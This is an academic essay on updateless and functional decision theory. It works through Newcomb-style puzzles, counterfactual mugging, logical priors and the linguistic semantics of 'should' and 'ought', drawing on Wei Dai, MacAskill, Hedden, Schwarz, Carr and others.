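Wei Dai noticed one such problem after proposing UDT and presented it in the post *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. A predictor tells the agent that he has just copied her and given each copy a different number, 1 or 2. Hers is 1. Each copy chooses option A or option B, and the two can't communicate. If they choose different options, each gets $10; otherwise, neither gets anything. The copies have the same aims, so the best policy is obviously for the copy with one number to choose A and the copy with the other number to choose B.

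The first version of UDT does not reliably find this policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the formulas for that version, UDT1, and for its successor, UDT1.1. Let x be the input an agent receives, y an output she could give, and f a mapping that assigns an output to every possible input. Let e be a complete history of the world and U(e) its utility. M is the probability that e would come about if her algorithm returned y on input x, or if it implemented the mapping f. She is to maximise:

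UDT1: Σₑ M(x, y, e) · U(e), by choosing an output y for the input x

UDT1.1: Σₑ M(f, e) · U(e), by choosing a mapping f

Under UDT1, copy 1 considers what would follow if her algorithm returned A on input 1, and what would follow if it returned B. Neither supposition settles what the algorithm returns on input 2. As *Functional Side Effects* points out, any reason copy 1 has for choosing A is equally a reason for copy 2, so they will probably both choose A and get nothing. Tossing coins instead would earn them $5 each on average.

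Under UDT1.1, the agent compares all four mappings. Two assign the same option to both numbers and are worth nothing, and the other two are worth $10 to each copy. She picks one of the $10 mappings and only then looks up her own number in it. These two are tied, but identical copies will break the tie the same way if they use a fixed rule such as alphabetical order.

Wei Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would automatically produce the best overall strategy, because UDT1 takes account of correlations between copies. He quotes the original explanation of this mistake in a comment on *UDT1.01*, a later essay about the theory. *UDT1.01* explains why the assumption can fail by treating the agent's versions in different situations as players in a game. Even players with identical aims can be stuck in a combination of moves that none can improve alone, although all would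 gain if several changed their moves together.

Here people used an intuition about the best policy to correct UDT1's formula, and nobody defended the formula. The correction was easy because UDT1 was meant to maximise expected utility by the agent's prior, yet the numbered copies get $0 when $10 is available. Bomb is different because taking the box with the bomb does maximise expected utility by the prior, and the intuition is that one still shouldn't take it.

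One could try to keep UDT1 by giving the agent an M on which the other copy chooses B if she chooses A. She would then succeed, but the objection is that this is cheating, because whoever selects M must already know the right answer. A general method for estimating what follows from an algorithm's output would give no grounds for favouring that M over one on which both copies choose the same option.

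Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer to compare whole policies, and that this makes a difference in certain problems with several agents. A commenter in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* gives an example with one agent and a predictor. The agent learns whether a digit is 0 or 1, and then acts or refrains. The predictor, who knows her algorithm but not the digit, forecasts the probability p that she acts if it is 0 and the probability q that she acts if it is 1. Her utility is p − 100(p − q)².

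Always acting is worth 1 to her, and always refraining is worth 0. But suppose she expects to refrain whatever the digit is, and considers changing only her response to the digit she sees. Acting would bring her 1 − 100 = −99 if the digit is 0, and −100 if it is 1. So she refrains and misses the better policy, which requires changing both responses at once.

*Functional Side Effects* nevertheless prefers UDT1 to its successor, UDT1.1. Under UDT1.1, copy 1 reasons as though she had complete control over copy 2, which seems fair only when they want the same thing. Suppose copy 1 dies if the letters match and copy 2 dies if they differ. Exactly one copy dies under every mapping, so an agent who doesn't yet know her number has no reason to prefer any of them. If she settles on "A for both", copy 1 dies, though she could have saved herself by choosing B. *Functional Side Effects* favors choosing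 at random in this case, to avoid being predictable to the other copy.

A commenter replied that an agent under UDT1.1 doesn't read her number until she has chosen a mapping. If reading it will change what she wants, she has even more reason to choose first. This is a good reply for an agent who can foresee the change and cares about both copies. It is a weaker reason for copy 1 to follow the mapping once she knows her number and cares only about herself. Wei Dai's selfish agent in Bomb had the same problem.

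### Guards and inmates

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against causal decision theory (CDT) on the grounds that its followers would choose to abandon it. One critic has turned the same argument against FDT. In the critic's example, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against her clone. One of them is the guard and the other is the inmate, and each knows her own role. The inmate gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. The guard's payoffs follow the same pattern, but each is 1 higher.

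In Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula, a follower of FDT considers what would happen if her decision function had a different output for exactly what she has observed. The guard and the inmate have each observed which role they are in, and the function can return a different output for each role. So when either imagines a change in her own output, the other's stays the same. Each then gains 1 by defecting, so both defect.

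| Policy | Guard | Inmate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate in both roles | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| cooperate only as guard | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| cooperate only as inmate | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| defect in both roles | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

An agent who expected to be in this situation, with an equal chance of either role, would want to cooperate in both, so she would not want to be a follower of FDT as published. The critic considers whether a deeper computation might produce both outputs and so connect them. This doesn't help, because supposing a different output in FDT cuts the links between that output and whatever produced it, and the change affects only what depends on the output.

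A reader pointed the critic to the footnote about choosing policies. A version of FDT that compares the four rows of the table recommends cooperating in both roles. The critic accepted that the problem affects only the simpler versions of FDT and UDT, but was disappointed that such an important distinction was in a footnote.

This repair requires a single policy that covers both players. No single policy covers two followers of FDT who have different aims and background knowledge, because their decisions respond to different inputs and serve different ends. Another critic notes that the published work carefully limits its claims about cooperation to identical copies, although people often credit the theory with securing cooperation more widely.

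### Predictors who don't run the agent's function

FDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's forecast depends on the same function as the agent's choice. But *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues that most ways of predicting people don't involve that function. The predictor might look only at nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. He might go by the agent's past behaviour, or paint the $1,000 box her favourite colour, knowing she will find it hard to leave behind. He only has to do slightly better than chance. In all these cases, FDT seems to treat the connection between choice and forecast as a mere correlation and to recommend taking both boxes.

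Demski suggested to MacAskill that defenders of FDT could accept this. MacAskill answers that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because people who favour taking one box don't seem to make that depend on whether the predictor runs a simulation.

Demski's suggestion is easier to accept if we consider which policy is best when the predictor uses nationality. Suppose half the people who play are Scots, 90% of Scots take one box, and 10% of the English do. The predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and for nobody else, so he is right 90% of the time. One-boxers then average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, but only because more of the one-boxers are Scots. A Scot gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, while an English player gets nothing for taking one and $1,000 for taking both. Anyone who knows her own nationality therefore does better with two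 boxes, and evidential decision theory (EDT) agrees, because her choice tells her nothing more about the prediction.

The result is similar if the predictor looks only at the agent's earlier choices. Her best policy is then to take one box until the last round and then take both. The intuition that she should also take one box in the last round therefore doesn't favour the best policy.

The difficulty is greater when the agent can't observe the trait that the predictor uses, such as a gene. Her choice is then evidence about the box even for her, and one-boxing is the better policy if one measures policies evidentially. FDT still recommends taking two boxes. Its defenders can hardly object to this, since they also want the agent to pet the kitten in the parasite case, where an unobserved cause also affects both her choice and what happens to her. Anyone who wants to take one box and pet the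 kitten has to find a difference between a predictor who checks for a gene and a parasite that simply has two effects.

MacAskill doubts that this line can be drawn in a principled way. Suppose a physical condition S causes people to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money appears because somebody examines people for S and rewards those who have it. A defender of FDT may want to recommend one box here, but it is odd that adding another person to the causal chain should matter so much. Now consider a long series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated until it is itself a predictor. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation.

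A sudden change of advice isn't a fault in itself. EDT also switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, but the two options have almost the same expected utility at that point. FDT has no such gradual transition if a process either runs the agent's function or doesn't. Assuming a perfect forecast, a $1,000 advantage for two-boxing becomes a $999,000 advantage for one-boxing once the process counts as running the function.

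*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* makes the transition gradual by discounting doubtful matches. If a real match would make the forecast perfect, the agent should take one box whenever she is more than 0.1% confident that the match is real. But this assumes there is a fact about whether the match is real, and MacAskill denies that.

### What the calculators compute

MacAskill bases this denial on the two calculators that differ only in where they show a minus sign. Nothing inside the calculators determines whether they run the same algorithm. If the second one's minus sign means what ours does, it works out the answer and then flips its sign, which is a different algorithm. If its minus sign marks positive numbers, only the notation differs.

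The same applies to a predictor who simulates the agent in full detail. Depending on how we interpret the simulation's outputs, it runs either her algorithm, in which case FDT recommends taking one box, or a different algorithm, in which case FDT recommends taking two. FDT's advice would then depend on an arbitrary choice of notation, even in the case it handles best.

The relabelling test in *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* handles the calculator example but makes a second problem worse. MacAskill observes that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to map its states onto a computation's. Under one of these mappings, some part of the US economy might match the agent's decision function. When she imagined choosing differently, she would then also have to imagine a different economy, even though the economy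 has nothing to do with her boxes. So a defender needs a rule that permits some relabellings and excludes others.

Soares and Fallenstein raise a practical form of the same difficulty when they ask how an agent can recognise her own algorithm if someone has written it in a foreign programming language or deliberately disguised it. Finding perfect copies wouldn't be enough, because an opponent might do what she does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, or might rely on a rough model of her.

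They also describe a version of UDT that avoids searching the world for copies. The agent has a description of her own algorithm, A, and a description of her surroundings as a program, E, which computes the outcome. She goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, she checks her policies in turn, looking for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that if A returns that policy, E produces that outcome. She adopts the first policy for which she finds a proof. The proof has to account for any copies of her in her surroundings, however disguised.

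They apply this to the AI system that a researcher can blackmail using a copy of its original code. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if there is no blackmail, −100 if the system pays and −150 if it refuses and suffers the damage. No proof shows that paying leads to 0, since the researcher blackmails systems that pay. The system refuses because there is a proof that refusing leads to 0: the copy would also refuse, so the researcher would not blackmail the system.

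However, a false statement implies every statement. Consider a trivial algorithm that always returns "Low", where Low is worth 1, Medium 2 and High 3. We can prove that this algorithm doesn't return "Medium", so we can also prove that if it did, the outcome would be 3. The method may therefore pick Medium as the best policy, although High is better. Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent who uses the method on herself avoids this problem. If it were provable in arithmetic that she would not choose some policy, she could prove that the policy led to the best outcome and would choose it, which is a contradiction. They don't consider this a solution, because it doesn't explain what it means to ask what would happen if an algorithm returned something else, and because the method works only where proofs are available.

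Schwarz notes that FDT relies on impossible suppositions by design. MacAskill objects that if we take them literally, the nearest world in which a piece of arithmetic is false would have quite different laws of physics, and perhaps no atoms. The agent is plainly not meant to consider such a world when she wonders about a box.

These objections are weaker against Wei Dai's own theory. In *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a commenter reports Soares's recollection that Wei Dai does not accept FDT's way of imagining impossible outputs. Wei Dai hopes instead for an account on which the agent treats her output as evidence while she is still uncertain about mathematics. Soares recalls this as one reason Wei Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. An agent who reasons evidentially needs to know only how strongly the simulation's output is correlated with hers, not whether it runs "the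 same" algorithm. But she does need probabilities for mathematical facts, and it isn't clear which ones she should use.

### A coin made of mathematics

This matters in a version of counterfactual mugging where the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, he lets the agent check it and then asks her for $1,000. If it is odd, he gives her $1,000,000 provided she would have paid had it been even. She checks, and the digit is even.

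If her prior probability is the same for an odd digit as for an even one, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. If her prior includes the digits of pi, paying just loses her $1,000. In general, she should pay if her prior probability of "odd" is above about 0.1%.

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Before an ordinary toss, everyone agrees that each side has a probability of one half, but the digit always had its value, even when particular people hadn't worked it out. In response, a reader asks whether one should still pay if the "coin" is the 10,000th positive integer, the smallest non-negative integer, or simply 0. Almost nobody would pay because 0 might have been odd. An updateless theorist who pays for the digit of pi therefore has to say how much mathematics the prior should include,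 which the formula doesn't specify.

A commenter in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* doubts that the case makes sense. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to know what the agent would have done after checking that it was even. But if she had checked, she would have found that it was odd. One suggested answer is that the predictor can look for short proofs. Anything follows from the false statement that the digit is even, including both that she pays and that she refuses. If the proof that she pays is much shorter, he can treat paying as what she would have done.

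*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* gives a reason for paying. An agent's designers might be unable to calculate the digit, even if the agent they are about to build can. Given what they believe, they should build an agent who pays. So the right theory might have the agent inherit a "logical prior" from her designers, which leaves open the mathematical questions they couldn't answer.

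According to the same post, she should still calculate the digit if someone offers her an ordinary bet on it. The two recommendations are compatible because what she would bet if the digit were odd does not affect what she wins if it is even. For the same reason, an updateless agent eats the sandwich she turns out to prefer.

A logical prior makes the advice depend on an agent's origins. Two agents with the same knowledge and aims could face the mugger, and one should pay while the other should refuse because the second agent's designers happened to know more about pi. Critics of updateless theories will find this bizarre. Some supporters have described the logical prior as recording how much its creator arbitrarily cares about various impossible worlds, which does little to answer the criticism.

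Demski now considers the need for a prior a drawback of UDT. In the essay where he argues that good advice doesn't set an agent's decisions against one another, he writes that UDT defines an optimal way of deciding for each problem of a suitable kind, but not a single way that is optimal for all of them. Whoever applies the theory has to supply the prior, because the problem doesn't. CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs, aims and options, plus causal information in the case of CDT. He thinks they are held to a higher standard in this respect, though they may be optimal in fewer problems. The drawback is small if the agent already has a prior, and he suggests that it could be stored as part of her state of mind, alongside her updated beliefs.

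*UDT1.01* makes a related complaint about how much information the prior must contain. An agent who makes just ten choices, with two possible observations and two possible acts each time, has around 10³⁰⁸ policies, and her prior must specify how her surroundings would respond to each. She can't assume that similar policies have similar results, because a predictor could reward exactly one policy and punish the rest. An updating agent acquires her information gradually, whereas UDT1.1 needs all of it in the problem description from the start. *UDT1.01* concludes that progress requires restricting the kinds of surroundings the theory has to handle.

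### Knowing too much about the predictor

An agent can also do badly because she is better at mathematics than the predictor. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a version of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. The predictor can't simulate her, so he relies on general reasoning about how agents like her decide.

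She works out what he has predicted. The prediction is now fixed whichever output she imagines giving, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000. The predictor can foresee this reasoning without running it in detail, so he leaves the opaque box empty, and her simulation shows her this. She ends up with $1,000, while a less capable agent who couldn't simulate him might have taken only the opaque box and received $1,000,000.

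Choosing a policy in advance helps only if the agent chooses before she runs the simulation, or uses a prior that leaves the result open. Like the digit of pi, the prediction is a mathematical fact that she can calculate. An agent who follows an updateless theory ignores her observation that the box is empty, but this makes no difference if her prior already includes the result of the simulation.

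Whether the failure occurs depends on the details of the setup. In Vladimir Slepnev's formal model, either the agent or the predictor has more computing power, and the other has stronger axioms, which can prove that everything the first one's axioms imply is true. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* finds that the proof-searching version of UDT takes one box for the right reasons in one arrangement and two boxes in the other. Some readers object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the predictor can predict an agent who reasons in general terms but not one who simulates him, so the outcome depends on how she reaches her decision as well as what she decides. They compare it to a problem that rewards people for choosing boxes in alphabetical order.

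Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Slepnev in which superior knowledge still hurts an agent, even though no predictor rewards a particular way of thinking. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise neither gets anything. The human doesn't really understand UDT but has heard that it is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9, expecting the agent to adapt. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

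It isn't obvious that she has made a mistake. If humans always write 9 against powerful predictors, $1 is the most she can get. But suppose a proportion r of them would learn that she always writes 5 and write 5 themselves. Always writing 5 would then earn her 5r dollars on average, which is more than $1 if r is above 20%. The best policy depends on how humans would respond to policies she doesn't have, so her prior also has to include beliefs about those responses.

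Two agents can also each try to be the one who doesn't adapt. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* examines a theory that chooses a policy by estimating how other agents would respond to it. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A driver who follows this theory always goes straight because she expects the other driver to see this and learn to swerve, as she would in his place. If he follows the same theory, he goes straight too, and they crash because each chose a policy as though the other would choose second.

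### When there is more than one best policy

In the numbered-copies problem and the guard and inmate's dilemma, everyone can work out what the agent should have planned, and a formula that gives a different plan needs fixing. But in the problems of the digit of pi, the number game and the game of chicken, people who agree that the agent should follow her best policy can still disagree about which policy that is.

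*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* shows that the disagreement can persist even when the probabilities are settled. A predictor draws a program at random, runs it, and fills the opaque box if the program takes one box. The agent is also a program. By an enormous coincidence, the predictor drew hers, and she is told so. It seems that she should take one box, because then the program he ran did too, and she gets $1,000,000. If she takes both, he left the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000.

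The programmer who wrote her is choosing between a program that takes one box when it learns of such a coincidence and a program that always takes both. The predictor's draw doesn't depend on which of them she writes. If he draws the first program, the box is full, and an agent running the second program collects $1,001,000, while an agent running the first collects $1,000,000. If he draws any other program, the two do equally well. So the programmer should write the program that always takes both boxes.

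The agent and her programmer can agree on every probability before the draw and still disagree about which policy is best, because they hold different things fixed. The agent imagines her own program giving a different output, which would also change what the predictor saw if he drew that program, whereas the programmer imagines putting a different program in the agent's place, which wouldn't affect the draw. Both are asking which policy is best ex ante, so the agent can't decide which comparison to make just from the intuition that she should follow the best policy.

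## What "should" is asked about: acts, available options and information

An agent and her programmer can disagree about the best policy because they are asking different questions, and the dispute about the full box may be similar. Those who say the agent should take both boxes may be evaluating an act given what she can see, while those who say she should leave the $1,000 may be evaluating a policy given what she knew before she looked. MacAskill's global expected utility theory evaluates acts and characters separately. If "should" shifts its meaning in the same way, perhaps neither side is wrong.

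Philosophers and linguists have studied how "should" and "ought" depend on what an agent knows and what she can do. Most of their cases involve no predictor, which makes it easier to see what the words contribute.

### Ten miners and two shafts

*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) discusses a case from Parfit's work. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and we don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and we have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

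| | Miners in shaft A | Miners in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| block shaft A | 10 live | 0 live |
| block shaft B | 0 live | 10 live |
| block neither | 9 live | 9 live |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five of them on average, so we should block neither and save nine. Blocking shaft A would be better only if we were more than 90% confident that the miners were in it.

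It also seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, we should block A, and that if they are in shaft B, we should block B. They must be in one or the other. So it appears to follow that we should block A or we should block B, although we have just agreed that we should block neither.

A common response is that "should" has two senses. Objectively, one should do what is best given all the facts, and subjectively, what is best given what one knows. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that the objective sense doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A driver approaching a blind crossing on a country road should slow down, even though there is probably no car coming and speeding through is therefore probably the objectively best act. Knowing which act would probably turn out best isn't enough, because she also has to consider how bad the outcome would be if a car were coming.

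The subjective sense, on the other hand, makes advice hard to understand. Suppose we say that we should block neither shaft, and someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you should block shaft A." She is disagreeing with us, but if we meant only that blocking neither was the best choice given our information, what we said was true and she has no reason to deny it. Saying that she uses the objective sense doesn't help, because then she is changing the subject rather than disagreeing with us.

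Two senses of "should" also aren't enough. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow. She knows that leaving both shafts open is a gamble, and that blocking shaft A is the way to be sure of saving nine. When she tells us to block A, she is relying on more information than we have but less than all the facts.

Kolodny and MacFarlane instead hold that what one ought to do depends on a body of information, which an "if" clause can change. When we say "if the miners are in shaft A, we should block A", we add their location to the information and then ask what would be best. We don't have that information when we decide, so we can't conclude that we should block one of the shafts. The drawback is that modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", isn't valid for such sentences. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic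 Modals* (2026) reaches the same result differently, by interpreting "should" relative to a context-dependent way of dividing up the possibilities.

### Is the ex ante "should" another reading?

One might hope to treat the hitchhiker the same way. Perhaps she should pay relative to what she knew in the desert, but keep her money relative to what she knows in the city.

This doesn't work, because evaluating a policy by one's earlier information is different from acting as though one had learned nothing since. In the miners case, the best policy ex ante is to block whichever shaft we learn the miners are in, and to block neither if we learn nothing. That policy always agrees with what we should do given our latest information. The hitchhiker can ask in the desert what she should do if she reaches the city. On Kolodny and MacFarlane's account, the "if" adds her arrival to the information used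 to answer that question. Both EDT and CDT then recommend keeping the money, just as they will when she gets there.

Her best policy is easier to express if the "should" governs the whole conditional, as in "it should be that, if she reaches the city, she pays". Kolodny and MacFarlane consider this form for the miners and reject it as a solution to their puzzle, but it suits policies well, since a policy is a collection of such conditionals. However, it doesn't settle what she should do on arrival. To get from "it should be that, if she arrives, she pays" to "she should now pay", she needs a principle that lets her apply the best policy's instruction to the act she is now choosing. Updateless theorists accept that principle and their opponents reject it, so the original disagreement remains.

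In *The If P, Ought P Problem*, Carr argues that information affects "ought" in two ways, which can vary independently. This suggests a possible definition of an updateless "should", which would use the agent's current information to identify her situation and her prior to rank the policies.

People probably don't ordinarily use "should" this way when they are deciding. When an adviser tells us where the miners are, we ask what we should do given that information. We do use earlier information in hindsight, as when we say that someone should have insured a house that never burned down. But then we are evaluating a choice the owner made with that information, whereas in counterfactual mugging the agent had no choice to make before the coin landed.

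### Professor Procrastinate

What one should do also depends on what one can do, and it is hard to say how one's own later choices should be taken into account. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) describe a professor who is invited to review a book. He is able to accept and write the review, and that would be best. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the review off and never write it. That would be worse than declining, which would let someone else review the book.

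Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, the view that whether Professor Procrastinate should accept the invitation to review a book depends on what would actually happen if he did, including what he would later choose to do. Because he would not write the review, actualism implies that he should decline. According to possibilism, he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him over time, which is to accept and write the review. Actualism seems to excuse him from a duty because of his own laziness, but following possibilism would predictably lead to the worst outcome, in which he accepts and does not write the review.

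Suppose a man is asked to write a review. Accepting and writing it is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that he would write it, accepting has an expected value of 2. Someone who treats his later conduct as an uncertain fact will therefore tell him to decline. A possibilist will tell him to accept, because accepting and writing the review is the best course of action open to him.

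Jackson and Pargetter hold that the professor ought to decline, but also that he ought to accept and write the review. Hedden (2012) explains in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that they don't think this prevents him from doing everything he ought to do, because if he did accept and write the review, it would no longer be true that he ought to have declined. Hedden points out that this works only for the objective "ought". If what the professor ought to do depends on his present beliefs, writing the review later wouldn't resolve the conflict, because it wouldn't change what he believes now.

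Policy-based theories can face the same problem as possibilism. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, for example, also implies that the alcoholic should go to the bar even though she expects to start drinking. One can repair the theory by evaluating policies by what would happen if she adopted them, including the chance of a lapse. Meacham notes that binding could mean either having an extra act that leads directly to a plan's outcome or having the willpower to carry the plan out. The alcoholic has neither, so the best plan for someone with perfect willpower is not much use to her.

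Possibilism still differs from the view that the best policy settles what one should do. The professor can achieve his good outcome until the deadline. The agent facing the full box has only one choice left, and taking both boxes is the best course still open to her. Actualists and possibilists can therefore both recommend it, but updateless theorists disagree. Someone could therefore tell the alcoholic to stay at home and the hitchhiker to pay, since the alcoholic doubts that she will keep to her plan, whereas the hitchhiker in the city only has to hand over the money.

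### What an agent can choose now

Hedden thinks the puzzle about the professor comes from a mistaken idea of what the professor's options are. He illustrates this with Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast-flowing creek. She is able to wade across, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. If "wade across" were one of her options, its expected utility would leave out the danger of trying and failing, because wading across means reaching the other side. So Hedden requires an agent to be able to take each of her options, and to believe that she can. He also requires that anyone with the same beliefs and desires have the same options. He argues that only decisions meet all these requirements, so an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make now.

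To determine which decisions an agent can make, Hedden uses Michael Bratman's view that you can't decide to do something if you believe you would fail to do it even after deciding. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle supports this view. Someone offers you a large sum for deciding now to drink a toxin in an hour that will make you briefly ill. You will get the money even if you never drink it. But you know that you will change your mind when the time comes, so it seems that you can't make the decision. In the same way, the professor can't decide to accept and write the review. Hedden concludes that the professor should decide to decline, and that anyone who wants to criticise him should criticise his weakness of will.

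The toxin puzzle closely resembles the hitchhiker's problem. A follower of CDT in the desert knows that she will see no reason to pay once she reaches the city. If Bratman is right, she can't decide now to pay later. An agent who accepts an updateless theory can, since she expects to go through with it. So the plans available to an agent depend partly on which decision theory she accepts. Hedden mentions a rival view, associated with Elizabeth Anscombe, that you can decide to do what you know you won't do. For example, a prisoner might resolve not to betray his comrades although he knows he will break under torture. On that view, the CDT follower could decide to pay, but deciding wouldn't help her, because the driver wants to know whether she will actually pay.

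According to Hedden, a decision to carry out a sequence of acts can be an option, but the sequence itself cannot. He applies this to Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is a socialist at 20 and knows that he will be a conservative at 60, when he will inherit $100,000. At 20 he can sign a contract that will give $50,000 of the inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, since they cancel out. But at each age he prefers to make the donation available to him then, whatever he does at the other age.

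If at 20 he believes that he can't control what he will do at 60, both donations can be rational even though they waste $100,000. Hedden compares the man at 20 and the man at 60 to two prisoners who each defect. We don't call the prisoners irrational as a pair, and Hedden thinks we shouldn't call a person's life irrational either. Eve can likewise be rational in taking each piece of the apple and still be expelled from Eden. But if she believes that she would keep to a decision to stop after 100 pieces, that decision is one of her options, and it is better than deciding to eat them all.

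Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, agrees that an agent's options must be something internal, but argues that they can't be decisions as Hedden describes them. A skilled marksman can hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways, and he adjusts his aim when the wind picks up. "He decides to hit the target" doesn't distinguish between these choices. A description of the exact forces in his joints would, but he couldn't recognise it as what he had decided. Schwarz also doubts that people can always be certain what they have decided, or certain that they are able to decide it.

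He proposes that each option corresponds to a control state, an internal state through which beliefs and desires direct behaviour. It is like a command a robot sends to its motors. The agent's probabilities include a label for each control state, and she learns from experience what tends to follow when she chooses it. A robot might learn that one command has an 80% chance of moving it left and a 20% chance of leaving it where it is. When we decide what to cook tonight, the immediate result is only an intention. So an agent can choose a state now that makes it likely she will follow a policy, but she can't choose all the acts the policy will require in advance.

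Hedden's and Schwarz's accounts of options don't refute updateless theories, because a theory of options determines which things an agent should rank but not how she should rank them. On both accounts, an agent at the full box can't choose a whole policy, but she can decide to leave the $1,000, which is all that updateless theories require of her. Those theories use policies to rank the acts open to her.

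The two accounts do count against the stronger claim that the agent at the full box is also choosing what the predictor's simulation did. Schwarz treats something as within an agent's power only if an available decision would bring it about. He thinks we should probably not count reasoning that runs backwards from a decision to whatever led to it. On his account, the agent can't now bring it about that the predictor filled the box. A follower of FDT who says she chooses a function's output wherever anyone computes it is using "choose" in a different sense, which she needs to defend.

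### Advising an agent and designing one

Abram Demski suggests that people disagree about decision problems partly because they have different ideas of what decision theory is for. One idea is that it gives advice. An adviser takes an agent's beliefs, desires and available acts as given and recommends the best act. CDT and EDT suit this idea because they work from the agent's present state alone.

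On another view, decision theory is a theory of design. The designer chooses a decision procedure, which takes any decision situation as input and returns an act. A decision problem then describes what would happen to an agent with a given procedure. The procedure may be used more than once, as when a predictor simulates the agent before she makes her real choice. A designer has to ask which procedures would lead an agent to a full box, whereas an adviser who meets her in front of it takes for granted that she got there.

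The design reading makes some familiar problems look strange. Demski considers a relative of the parasite case, in which a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. If everyone in the problem follows that advice, everyone smokes, so smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion and the correlation stated in the problem doesn't hold. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when she uses that procedure. He thinks it unfair to judge a procedure by a choice based on false information.

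David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, wanted decision theory to also cover people who know themselves poorly. This is reasonable if the theory is meant to give advice, because someone who asks for help may be wrong about her own habits, and it would not help to tell her that a well-designed agent would never have been in her position.

Demski rejects the view that advisers and designers are answering different questions and are both right, because he thinks good advice must also take account of the purpose that connects an agent's decisions. His opponents can accept his definition of a decision problem as a tool for designers but deny that someone already at the full box has to think like a designer. Distinguishing advisers from designers makes the disagreement clearer, but the agent still has two different recommendations.

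José Luis Bermúdez distinguishes three uses of decision theory: guiding an agent's choices, assessing them, and explaining or predicting them. According to Buchak's (2009) review of his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, he argues that no version of the theory can do all three. Part of his argument is that guidance has to start from what the agent believes and wants at the moment of choice, whereas assessment and explanation treat her as one person over time.

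Bermúdez uses this against resolute choice. If a drinker at the bar now prefers to honour her earlier decision not to drink, she is only acting on her current preference. If she doesn't prefer to honour it, it is hard to see what could move her to do so. An updateless theorist might reply that an agent can act on a principle she accepts now without deferring to an earlier self. That answers the complaint about motivation, but the agent still needs a reason to accept the principle.

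Bermúdez also argues that the three uses depend on one another, so a theory that can't serve all of them can't serve any. Buchak doubts this. In Bermúdez's own examples, we assess people partly by facts they could not have used in deliberating, so perhaps a theory can be good for assessment without being a guide. If so, the best policy would have a role in assessment even if CDT is right about the act.

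Hedden would resist such a division, because he prefers a single "ought" that guides, evaluates and predicts. He thinks it unfair to criticise people for not doing something if they weren't in a position to know they ought to do it. But this worry doesn't apply at the full box, where the agent can calculate the value of every policy. She knows which act the best policy requires, so if she shouldn't do it, the reason isn't a lack of information.

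### Does "ought" contain a decision theory?

If the meaning of "ought" included a particular decision rule, one side of the dispute would be misusing the word. Some linguists have built something close to a decision rule into their accounts of the word, probably unintentionally.

The standard account comes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. Roughly, you ought to do something if you do it in all the best possibilities that the relevant information leaves open. Carr, in *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory*, tests this with a simpler version of the miners case. One of envelopes A and B contains $10 and the other is empty, but you have no idea which is which. Envelope C contains $9. You should take C, but if the $10 is in A, you should take A.

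No fixed ranking of possibilities makes both of these true. If we rank them by how much money you get, the best possibilities are those in which you happen to pick the $10, so the account implies that you should take A or B. Carr points out that this amounts to Maximax, the rule of choosing an act that could lead to the best possible outcome.

Cariani, Kaufmann and Kaufmann revised the account so that it ranks acts by what they guarantee. The revised account gives the right answers about the envelopes, but Carr shows that it amounts to Maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose you are 97% sure that the $10 is in A. Taking A is worth $9.70 on average, yet the revised account implies that you should take C. It implies the same even if C contains only $1, although picking A or B at random is worth $5 on average.

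Carr leaves the decision rule out of the meaning of "ought" and lets context supply it, along with the relevant information and values. In one conversation the rule might be to maximise expected money, and in another to avoid the worst case. Speakers can also mean whichever rule is correct, even if they don't know which one that is. An updateless rule would fit this framework if one built the agent's prior into the rule, because Carr's rules otherwise take only one body of information.

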